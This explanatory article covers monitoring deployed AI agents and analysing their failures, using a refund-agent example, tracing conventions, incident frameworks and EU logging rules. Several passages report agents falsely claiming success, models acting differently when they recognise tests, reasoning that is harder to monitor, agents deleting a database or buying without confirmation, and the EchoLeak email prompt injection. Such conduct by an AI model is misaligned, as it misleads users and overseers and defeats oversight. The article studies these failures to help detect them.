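# Monitoring deployed AI agents and analysing how they fail

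## Why a success rate does not explain failure

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. Companies use agents to write software, search documents and answer customers. Operators monitor deployed agents to find out how often they fail and in what way. Failure analysis sorts those failures into kinds and looks for their causes. The usual summary of an agent's performance is its success rate, the share of tasks it completes correctly, but two agents with the same success rate can have very different problems.

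### A refund agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived broken. The software around the model, known as the harness, puts this message into a prompt with the refund policy and a list of tools, and sends the prompt to the model. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request such as "look up order 4417". The harness executes the call and adds the result to the prompt, which the model uses to produce its next step. Over the following steps, the model checks the customer's identity, calls the payment tool and writes a confirmation. The harness stops when the model gives a final answer or a time limit expires. One such attempt, from request to final result, is called a run.

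A fault can be in the model or in the harness. For this reason, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI company Anthropic, treats evaluating "an agent" as evaluating both working together.

A run's trace is its ordered record. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) says each step contains the model's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action actually taken, and the observation that came back. It adds that many failures are visible only in the trace. The outcome is separate from the trace. For the refund agent, the outcome is where the money went. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent's last message announces a booking, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

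### Two versions with the same score

The shop tries two versions of its agent on the same 100 requests, and staff compare every payment with the original order. Each version completes 92 refunds correctly. Version A's eight failures are all timeouts. Version B times out once, and in its other seven failed runs it pays the wrong account, tells the customer that the money is on its way and closes the ticket.

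| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refunds | 92 | 92 |
| Timeouts | 8 | 1 |
| Payments to the wrong account | 0 | 7 |
| Runs that the agent reports as successful | 92 | 99 |

A failure mode is a named kind of failure, such as a timeout. The failure pattern is the share of all runs that falls into each mode, and here the two patterns have little in common.

Version A leaves eight customers waiting for refunds, which staff can finish by hand after checking that the time ran out before the payment was made. Version B sends seven customers' refunds to seven strangers, so the shop has to recover the money or pay twice.

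The failures also differ in how easy they are to detect. The harness records every timeout, but the wrong payments are silent failures, during which the automated checks continue to show no problem. An operator who relied on the agent's own reports would estimate a success rate of 99% for version B and 92% for version A, and would probably release version B.

Written checks help only if they test for the failure that occurs. Anthropic's guide contains an illustrative test for a support agent that handles a refund. The agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns. The ticket must end up resolved and the refund processed, and a language model grades the tone and clarity of the conversation. None of these checks compares the receiving account with the order, so small refunds to the wrong account could pass them all. Adding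 the missing check is easy for someone who already knows about this failure mode.

The two versions also need different repairs. A longer time limit or a faster payment service may fix version A, but neither would help with version B. To fix version B, the shop needs to find the root cause, which is the earliest fault whose correction would have prevented the failure. Perhaps the lookup tool returns two accounts for customers who have changed banks, and the model takes the first. The error then happens near the start of the run, but the shop only learns of it from an angry letter two weeks later. Huo and colleagues describe this pattern as typical of agents. One flawed step early on can affect later steps and become visible only at the end of the run, which often exceeds 40 steps when an agent works on software issues. Seven failures with identical symptoms may also have more than one cause.

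One response is to weight failures by their harm. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot separate a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. They propose a separate safety score. A language model checks each run against a list of constraints, and the worst violation in a run gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. To get the score, they multiply the share of runs with a violation by the average weight in those runs, then subtract the result from 1. If a payment to the wrong account has a weight of 1, version B scores 1 − 0.07 × 1 = 0.93. Version A scores 1 because its timeouts break no constraint.

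That does separate the two versions. But an agent with 28 minor violations at weight 0.25 would also score 0.93, because 0.28 × 0.25 is again 0.07, and it would need quite different repairs. Averages are also less informative when harm is very uneven. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this as common in agents, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for that reason. A better-weighted number helps rank versions, but the shop still has to know the failure modes to repair anything.

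### Why tests before release leave the question open

The shop could test more before release, and a check on the receiving account would have caught version B, but the result would still describe only the test set. Suppose 14 of the 100 test requests come from customers with two accounts on file, and the agent picks the wrong account for half of them, which gives the seven wrong payments. If 30 of every 100 live requests come from such customers, the expected number of wrong payments for the same agent rises to 15, and the success rate falls from 92% to 84%. This drop comes entirely from a change in the task mix, meaning the proportions in which different kinds of request arrive.

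A customer may also word the same request as "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan", and Rabanser and colleagues count an agent that handles only one of these as unreliable. They rerun tasks with rephrased instructions and with changes to the agent's environment, such as renamed or reordered data fields, different date formats, and tools that time out or return errors. The environment changes imitate what happens to a live agent when a supplier updates a tool or a database gets a new column. Each robustness score is the accuracy under the change divided by the accuracy without it, capped at 1. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the researchers found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

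Capable agents can fail badly in deployment. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. These incidents cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail, since they became known because something went wrong.

Even with the same request and tools, an agent's output can differ from run to run, because the model usually picks each piece of text at random, weighted by probability. Huo and colleagues point out that a test may pass once and fail the next time without any change to the system. So a score of 92% can mean at least two things. The agent may fail the same 8% of tasks every time, or it may fail any task 8% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference by running each task repeatedly, computing (2p − 1)² from the task's success rate p, and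 averaging over tasks. An agent of the first kind scores 1, and one of the second kind scores about 0.71. An engineer can reproduce the first kind's failures at will. With the second kind, a repeat of the failed task will probably succeed, and the chance that three attempts at one task all succeed is 0.92³, or about 78%.

Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

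A model may consider that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) reports a small experiment on whether behaviour does change. The experiment used a task that tempts the model to take a shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds more widely, tests before release will understate some failure modes. The size of the effect is largely unknown. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2 gives little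 or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour.

### What NIST found about monitoring after release

This moves part of the work to the period after release, where there is little established practice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, surveys the field. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, attended respectively by 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. The team also reviewed 87 papers that either described monitoring in real use or advanced the methods for it. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers under the same themes. The survey describes what practitioners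 and researchers find difficult, but it contains no measured failure rates, and its review of papers stops at June 2025.

Rao and colleagues define post-deployment as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation". They count any measurement in that period as monitoring, whether continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. They cover only the system and the components that interact with it directly, not wider matters such as economic trends. Their six categories follow, each with an example from the refund agent.

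| Category | What it asks | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Did the money reach the right account? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | How many runs time out? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Can customers understand a refusal? |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Can a false story extract a refund? |
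| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Does the agent carry out the required identity check? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do some groups of customers suffer more errors? |

Functionality and operational monitoring are the most directly relevant to how an agent fails. Version B's wrong payments fall under functionality monitoring and version A's timeouts under operational monitoring, so a team that watched only its infrastructure would miss version B, the more harmful of the two. Security and compliance monitoring matter when a failure involves an attacker or a broken rule. Human factors monitoring includes user feedback, which is one way operators learn of failures. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap.

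NIST found that people broadly know what they want to measure about functionality, but they lack agreed baselines, thresholds for when to act, and reliable reference answers against which to check live output. They also struggle to detect gradual decline. The main obstacle to operational monitoring is logging, because one system's records are scattered across many machines. Operational monitoring also received less attention than most of the other categories, both in the workshops and in the papers. One participant found it unclear what the plan is once somebody has detected an anomaly. NIST concludes that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are "nascent". The shop can therefore get a useful list of questions from NIST, but no tested procedure for answering them.

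### Fine-tuning

The agent itself may change after release, because its operator keeps trying to improve it. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how teams bring the latest customer feedback into fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset).

For the refund agent, the data might be several thousand past requests, each paired with the tool calls and replies that staff consider correct. A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how probable it makes each next piece of text. During fine-tuning, a training program takes an example, calculates how probable the model makes the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that output more probable. It repeats this over the whole set, often several times. Some methods adjust all the weights, while others train only a small number of added ones. The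 prompt, tools and harness can stay the same. An organisation may prefer fine-tuning to a longer prompt because the model has to process the prompt again at every step, which takes time and costs money, and because a prompt can hold only a limited number of examples. Staff may also follow habits that they can demonstrate in a thousand tickets but would struggle to write down as rules. A fine-tuned small model can sometimes replace a larger, more expensive one on a narrow task.

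However, a change to the weights is harder to inspect than a change to the prompt. If refunds start going wrong, an engineer can read a sentence that was added to the prompt and delete it, which isn't possible with a change to the weights. If the past tickets include refunds that staff sent to an outdated account, training makes the agent more likely to copy that mistake along with everything else in the tickets. The same weights also process every other request, so training on refunds can alter how the agent handles a complaint or a change of address.

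## What to record while an agent runs

The shop in the refund example knows that version B sent seven refunds to the wrong account, but it does not know why. If version B runs on a fine-tuned model, the tickets used to train it may contain outdated accounts. The lookup tool may list accounts in a misleading order, or an engineer may have changed the prompt. Staff can tell which of these happened only if they have the right records, and they have to choose what to record before they know what will go wrong.

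### A failed refund as a tree of spans

Monitoring software usually stores a trace as a tree of spans. A span records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. It has a name, a start time, an end time, an identifier and a set of named fields. It also includes the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it, so software can rebuild the tree when spans arrive out of order from several machines. Practitioners writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) put the work of any helper agent below the run that started it, so an engineer can follow a task from one agent to the next.

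One of version B's failed runs might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Seconds | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `invoke_agent refund-agent` | 0.0–8.2 | Customer asks for a refund on a broken kettle |
| 2 | 1 | `chat refund-ft-07` | 0.0–1.4 | Model requests a lookup of order 4417 |
| 3 | 1 | `execute_tool look_up_order` | 1.4–1.7 | Price 35.00; accounts ending 2210 (added 2019) and 7735 (added 2025) |
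| 4 | 1 | `chat refund-ft-07` | 1.7–2.9 | Model requests an identity check |
| 5 | 1 | `execute_tool verify_customer` | 2.9–3.6 | Identity matches |
| 6 | 1 | `chat refund-ft-07` | 3.6–5.1 | Model requests a payment of 35.00 to the account ending 2210 |
| 7 | 1 | `execute_tool pay_refund` | 5.1–6.0 | Payment accepted |
| 8 | 1 | `chat refund-ft-07` | 6.0–8.2 | Model tells the customer that the money is on its way |

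The model picks the wrong account in span 6, although span 3 already contains the newer one. Every operation finishes normally, so without the last column this trace would look just like the trace of a correct refund.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, so that records from different suppliers can go into one database. Its general format for traces, including the identifiers and times, is stable. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds field names for agents, and nearly all of these have the status "Development", meaning that they may still change. These are the main fields from spans 1 and 6:

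| Field | Value in the refund trace | When to record it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `invoke_agent` (span 1), `chat` (span 6) | Always | Development |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | `openai` | Always | Development |
| `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | `refund-agent`, `2026-11-30` | If available | Development |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `conv_88213` | If available | Development |
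| `gen_ai.request.model` | `refund-ft-07` | If available | Development |
| `gen_ai.request.temperature` (randomness of the output) | `0.7` | Recommended | Development |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` (length of the prompt) | `2140` | Recommended | Development |
| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Empty | Only if the operator opts in | Development |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Empty | Only if the operator opts in | Development |
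| `error.type` | Empty | If the operation fails | Stable |
| `server.address`, `server.port` | `models.example.com`, `443` | Address recommended, port with it | Stable |

The stable fields are enough to find version A's failures, because a timeout appears in the error field. Version B's wrong payments leave that field empty, and the evidence for them is in the message fields, which are experimental and off by default.

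*Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) gives three reasons for that default: prompts carry personal data, they can exceed the size limits of monitoring databases, and a tracing supplier probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. Tool call arguments are also not recorded by default, so the shop's standard trace would not contain the account number.

The conventions have changed quickly. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.41 added counts for reasoning text. In June 2026 the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository, which still had no official release on 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Holloran found everything there still marked Development on 4 December.

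Changes in field names can look like changes in the agent. OpenTelemetry asks existing software that uses version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep the old field names unless the operator switches, so two components of one agent may use different names for the same thing. A dashboard that searches only for the new name would miss the calls recorded under the old one. It therefore helps to record the version of the conventions along with the data.

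Some fields also need care even when their names stay the same. The value `openai` in the provider field may only mean that the model's server accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Suppliers also count tokens (short pieces of text) differently. Holloran notes that OpenAI's input token count includes text the supplier has cached from earlier calls, while Anthropic's excludes it, so the same workload can appear much cheaper on one than on the other. Holloran also warns that if automatic retries fall outside the span, a refused request followed by a success can look like one fast call.

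Many operators keep only a sample of traces to save money. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that software should fill in when a span starts, because a sampler may use them to decide whether to keep the trace. Nobody knows yet whether the run will fail. If the shop keeps a random 10% of runs, the chance that it loses all seven wrong payments is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. It could instead wait until each run ends and keep every trace with an error, but this would miss version B's failures, which have no error.

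### Working back from possible causes

A more reliable way to choose records is to list the causes that staff may later need to distinguish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for this, adapted from "human factors" methods in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. The framework's three categories of cause are system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

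System factors come from an agent's development and stay the same across uses. They include training data and human feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding (another word for the harness). A fault in one of these can cause a whole class of failures. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI suspected a combination of several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

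Contextual factors are features of the particular task and its surroundings. A request may be vague or conflict with other instructions, a tool may be unavailable or have too many permissions, and information may be missing, false or malicious. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history. When the service limits the number of lookups, the agent gives generic advice instead.

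Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts during a task. For example, a coding agent that adds payments to a website might overlook an existing function, misunderstand that subscriptions need repeat billing, build its own card form when a safer one exists, or leave out error handling. Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe behaviour and do not assume human-like thought. Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors, so one failure can have causes in all three categories.

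Applied to the kettle refund, the framework leads to a list of records:

| Possible cause | Category | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The training tickets contain outdated accounts | System | Training data, and the date on which the new weights went live |
| The system prompt tells the model to use the first account | System | Exact text of the system prompt |
| The harness cuts off the lookup result after one account | System | The tool's raw result and the prompt that the harness built from it |
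| The lookup tool does not mark the current account | Contextual | Raw result, tool version and tool documentation |
| The customer typed the old account number | Contextual | The customer's message |
| The model had clear information and still chose badly | Cognitive | Complete model input, written reasoning and tool call |

A log of the model alone is not enough, as the harness row shows. If the harness removed the second account, the model's input contains only one, and its choice looks reasonable. An engineer can find the fault only by comparing that input with what the tool returned.

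Ezell and colleagues sort the records into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information. Within the activity logs, system prompts and harness logs mainly help investigators check for system factors, while user prompts and outside information help them check for contextual ones. Written reasoning, the model's responses and actions, and basic data such as timestamps can be relevant to all three categories of cause. System documents and change logs help with system factors, and tool information helps with contextual ones. Settings such as the random seed, along with access to the model, mainly help investigators rerun the incident.

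Much of this material is sensitive, so they separate what an incident report should contain from what companies should keep in case investigators ask:

| Record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times, locations, and anonymised user and session identifiers |
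| System documentation and access | Links to public documents, exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings | Training methods and data, component details, evaluation results, safety measures and change logs; in severe cases, secure access to the model and harness |
| Tool information | Each tool's version, functions, instructions, access requirements and use of personal data | Actions attempted, data returned, instructions given to the agent, how it got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

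They use EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show why the second column is needed. Hidden instructions in an email could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data. From public information, they could tell that the harness had failed to filter the email and the reply, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They argue that the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the change logs would let investigators be more precise and judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

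The framework is a proposal that its authors apply to one case in detail. They did not measure whether two investigators would assign the same incident to the same category, and they acknowledge that system and context can be hard to tell apart. The framework is most useful as a checklist of what to record, because that use depends less on telling them apart.

### Recording versions

Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep a change log for every new model version, covering its training data, feedback, learning methods and changes to the harness. Other parts of a deployed agent change on their own schedules, so each trace should include the version of every part the agent used.

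A model's name is a weak identifier. OpenTelemetry's conventions call for a fine-tuned model to have a more specific name than its base model, and they include separate fields for the model that the harness requested and the model that answered. But someone could still load new weights under the old name. A cryptographic hash would reveal the swap, because it is a short code computed from a file and it changes if anything in the file changes. If the shop has the files, it can record one hash for the base weights, one for any weights added in fine-tuning and one for the training set. For a model it uses through a supplier's service, it has to rely on the supplier's version label.

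The same method works for the system prompt and the tool definitions, which describe each tool to the model. OpenTelemetry advises against copying tool definitions into every trace by default because they can be large. The shop can store each version once and put only its hash in the trace.

Retrieved documents are easy to overlook. The conventions include an identifier for a data source, such as the shop's policy library, but the text inside it may change. If a refund policy changed on Tuesday, Monday's trace should include the earlier text. For the harness, the shop can record the code version, time limits, retry rules and any rule for shortening long histories.

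The record should also include the random seed and temperature, although they do not guarantee an identical rerun. OpenTelemetry describes repeated requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result".

### What the records leave out

Even a complete log covers only what passed through the agent's own components. In span 7 the payment service accepts the transfer, but the trace does not show whose account it reached. The shop has to check the payment system separately afterwards. It may also need the customer record as it was during the run, because staff may have corrected the account since then. This is why Ezell and colleagues ask for a tool's state before, during and after use. In their example of an agent that operates a web browser, snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

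Error messages often lose the cause of the failure as they pass between components. Suppose the bank rejects a payment with the message "account closed". The payment service converts this into a general server error, and the harness tells the model that the tool failed and that it should try again. The model repeats a payment that cannot succeed, and the trace contains three identical errors with no explanation. OpenTelemetry's error field is little help because it holds only a short category such as `timeout` or `500`, with `_OTHER` as the fallback. The shop has to store the original message at the component that first received it, and pass the trace's identifier along so that staff can find the original message later.

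Some operations leave no span at all. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, does not pass its trace-export settings to the programs it starts, including tool servers. Those programs need their own settings, or their records will be missing. Records can also be lost when the monitoring service is down. The CNCF practitioners accept that loss and send traces in the background so that a slow service cannot hold up the agent. They also write every tool call to an append-only record, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Complete, unaltered records matter most when investigators reconstruct a serious incident.

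Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that many models produce before they act. It can be very informative. OpenAI's models, for example, wrote about cheating on tests before they did it. For span 6, a line such as "two accounts, I will use the first" would seem to explain the choice of account. But the text may not reflect what caused the action, as Ezell and colleagues point out, and some kinds of training can make it less informative. A model might write that it chose the account because it was the customer's main one, when in fact it chose the account because of its position in the list. The shop can check this by swapping the two accounts and rerunning the step several times. If the model keeps choosing the account in the same position, the written reason was wrong or at least incomplete.

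This problem seems to be growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models improve in this way, even a complete log of a model's output can lack an important reasoning step.

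### Translating internal activity into text

One response is to look inside the model. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information from one stage of the calculation to the next. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn them into readable text. Their method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives an activation h and writes a description V(h). The reconstructor R sees only this description and computes an estimate of the original numbers:

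ĥ = R(V(h))

Training adjusts both models to bring ĥ closer to h. Since the description is the only link between them, it has to carry information about the activation.

The researchers used the method in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although the model had not written this. They supported these findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and agents that could use the method did better than those that could not.

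However, training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A description can contain a false detail and still help the reconstructor, so a plausible sentence about the refund would not prove why the model chose the old account. The researchers found that descriptions became more informative during training, but only on average. Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly.

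Most deployers cannot use this method because they call a model over the internet and have no access to its activations. A company that runs an open model itself could save the activations or recompute them from the stored input and the exact weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained translators for several popular open models, but fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a translator trained on the base model may be less accurate on the fine-tuned one.

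### Storage and personal data

Complete records take up a lot of space because the harness resends the growing history to the model at every step. If a run has 40 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the model's inputs total 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 820,000 tokens, of which only 40,000 are new. At about four bytes per token, storing every input in full takes 3.3 megabytes per run, while storing only the new text takes 0.16. With 10,000 runs a day, the shop would store about 33 gigabytes a day in the first case and 1.6 in the second. If it stores only the new text, an engineer must be able to rebuild each prompt exactly, including any shortening or omissions by the harness.

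Personal data is the harder problem, because a refund trace can contain a name, address, account number and whatever else the customer typed. The CNCF practitioners remove sensitive data from tool results before logging them, since many people may search the records after an incident. But if the shop replaces both account numbers with "REDACTED", nobody can see that the payment went to the wrong one. If it instead gives each number a consistent code, such as "account-A" or "account-B", and keeps the key elsewhere, staff can compare accounts without seeing the numbers. Free text is harder to clean this way, because a customer may mention an illness or a neighbour's name anywhere in a message.

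OpenTelemetry suggests that production systems upload message content to separate storage and leave only a reference in the trace. The shop could then let every engineer see times and errors but only a few people read the messages, and it could delete the messages on a different schedule.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. They recommend a longer period when agents handle risky matters, such as financial decisions or purchases from a user's account. They report that in May 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. These agreements protect privacy but limit any later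 investigation that depends on the developer's copy. Even 30 days can be too short, for example if a customer first notices a missing refund after six weeks.

### Who holds the records

The shop, the model's developer and the payment service each hold part of the evidence. The developer knows how it trained the model and may hold reasoning text that the shop never receives. The shop has the prompts, the harness logs and the customer's complaint, and the payment service knows where the money went. Users may also hold evidence, such as browser settings and the permissions they gave the agent. Ezell and colleagues found no dedicated, secure system for sharing detailed incident data among these parties, and they add that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents at all.

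Suppliers have begun to make their records easier to obtain. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced OpenTelemetry traces from its model interface, its software libraries and the agents it hosts. OpenAI lets customers download traces of agent sessions in the same format, if the organisation has enabled export and the user has permission. For Claude in Microsoft's office programs, Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* explains how a company can send the full record, including prompts and tool results, to its own server, where it controls retention and encryption. A shared format lets the shop join these records to its own if they all carry the same trace identifier. The shop still does not get the developer's training data or the payment service's internal logs.

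### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) will make keeping logs a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and education, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. The duty would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not an ordinary refund agent.

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The Act prescribes specific log fields only for certain biometric systems, so providers of other high-risk systems have to work out whether prompts, tool results or version hashes are necessary for those purposes.

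Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the automatic logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Under Article 18, providers must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. A deployer that leaves all its logs with an outside model developer may have little under its own control, and a default retention period of 30 days would delete the logs long before six months.

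Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Some fine-tuning may count as a substantial modification, in which case the organisation would need the documentation and logging that the Act expects of a provider.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

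## How failures come to light

A trace helps only after someone has decided to look at it. At 100 refunds a day, version B misdirects about 98 payments in the two weeks before the first angry letter arrives. Other signals arrive sooner, but most of them respond to version A's timeouts and not to version B's wrong payments:

| Signal | Version A's timeouts | Version B's wrong payments | When it arrives |
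|---|---|---|---|
| Program error | Yes | No | Within seconds |
| Check of the final state | Yes | Only if it compares accounts | Seconds to days |
| LLM judge | Yes | Only if it compares accounts | Minutes, or whenever the shop runs it |
| Rating | Probably low | Probably high | End of the conversation |
| Correction, interruption or abandoned session | Likely | Unlikely | During the conversation |
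| Handover to staff | Likely | Unlikely | During the conversation |
| Repeat contact or complaint | Likely | Likely, once the customer notices | Days to weeks |

### Errors and timeouts

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that serves language models, calls a failure "loud" if ordinary monitoring detects it, such as a crash, a rejected request or a timeout. Its silent failures return the normal success code. Engineers promptly investigated the catalogue's three loud failures, but one silent failure came to light only because a stress test happened to measure how well the model kept to its assigned persona. Bug trackers therefore underrepresent silent failures.

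An agent can fail a task even when each of its actions runs without error. *RUIBench* (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on robot tasks and found that 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed attempts, respectively, ended with a claim of completion. In one comparison, telling the agent about failed actions reduced the share of failed attempts that ended this way only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries reduced it to 75.0%, but the agent did not complete more tasks.

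### Checks of the final state

A final-state check compares the world after a run with what should be there. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) writes the check as a condition C on the state S′ after an action. C equals 1 only if S′ contains every expected effect. For the kettle refund, the condition might be:

C(S′) = [payment exists] ∧ [order = 4417] ∧ [amount = 35.00] ∧ [account = customer's current account]

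Version B meets the first three parts and fails the last. The check has to take the current account from the customer record, because if it took it from the agent's payment request, it would compare the wrong account with itself and pass. Software cannot work out these conditions from a tool call alone, so someone who knows the business has to write them for each task.

A check can also give the wrong result because of when it runs. A completed payment may take a while to appear in the database, so an early check could report a failure that never happened. The opposite error occurred in a stress test in *Incident-Arena* (2026), where an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved, each time after a test that succeeded in the brief gap before the fault returned. The benchmark's own outcome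 checks failed all 11 runs. A shop could check a refund when the payment service accepts it and again after the money should have arrived.

Even a well-timed check does not cover what the agent told the customer. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which a tool rejected an agent's attempt to deliver audio clips. The agent admitted the error in one run and claimed to have delivered the clips in the other, but both runs received full marks because the check covered only the final state.

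*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared the final state with the agent's last message in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight model families. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs. The simulated customer could check the result independently in the telecom tasks, which may explain the gap, but the domains also differ in other ways. Still, the shop could easily show customers the last four digits of the receiving account before it pays, which gives them a chance to object.

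### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a trace and decides whether the run failed. It can assess things that no database records, such as a rude reply or a misleading explanation, and the shop can run one on every trace within minutes. But a judge that relies on the conversation can be misled in the same way as the customer. Advani's judges gave runs higher completion scores when the agent used confident phrases, whether or not the action had happened. Even the best set-up was only moderately better than chance at spotting false claims of success.

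Better evidence helps a judge recognise false claims. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge that saw only the final images the agent had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For refunds, the equivalent would be to give the judge the payment and customer records but not the agent's closing message.

### Ratings

Users rarely leave ratings. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs up or down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *UXBench* (2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with an AI assistant. Ratings were much more common on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, which asks customers for a rating after every support chat. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026)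 report that customers rated 17% of 680,676 chats there.

A rating also measures the user's impression, which may be wrong. Version B's customers would probably rate the agent highly, because it has just told them that their money is on its way. Ratings can also be too low. In the Taobao experiment, chats that the agent completed without human help scored 0.858 points lower on a five-point scale than similar chats handled by people, yet customers were no more likely to contact the platform again about the same issue within seven days. Wang and colleagues think the agent's manner explains the low ratings. The agent handled only standardised requests, and the experiment took place in August 2024, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

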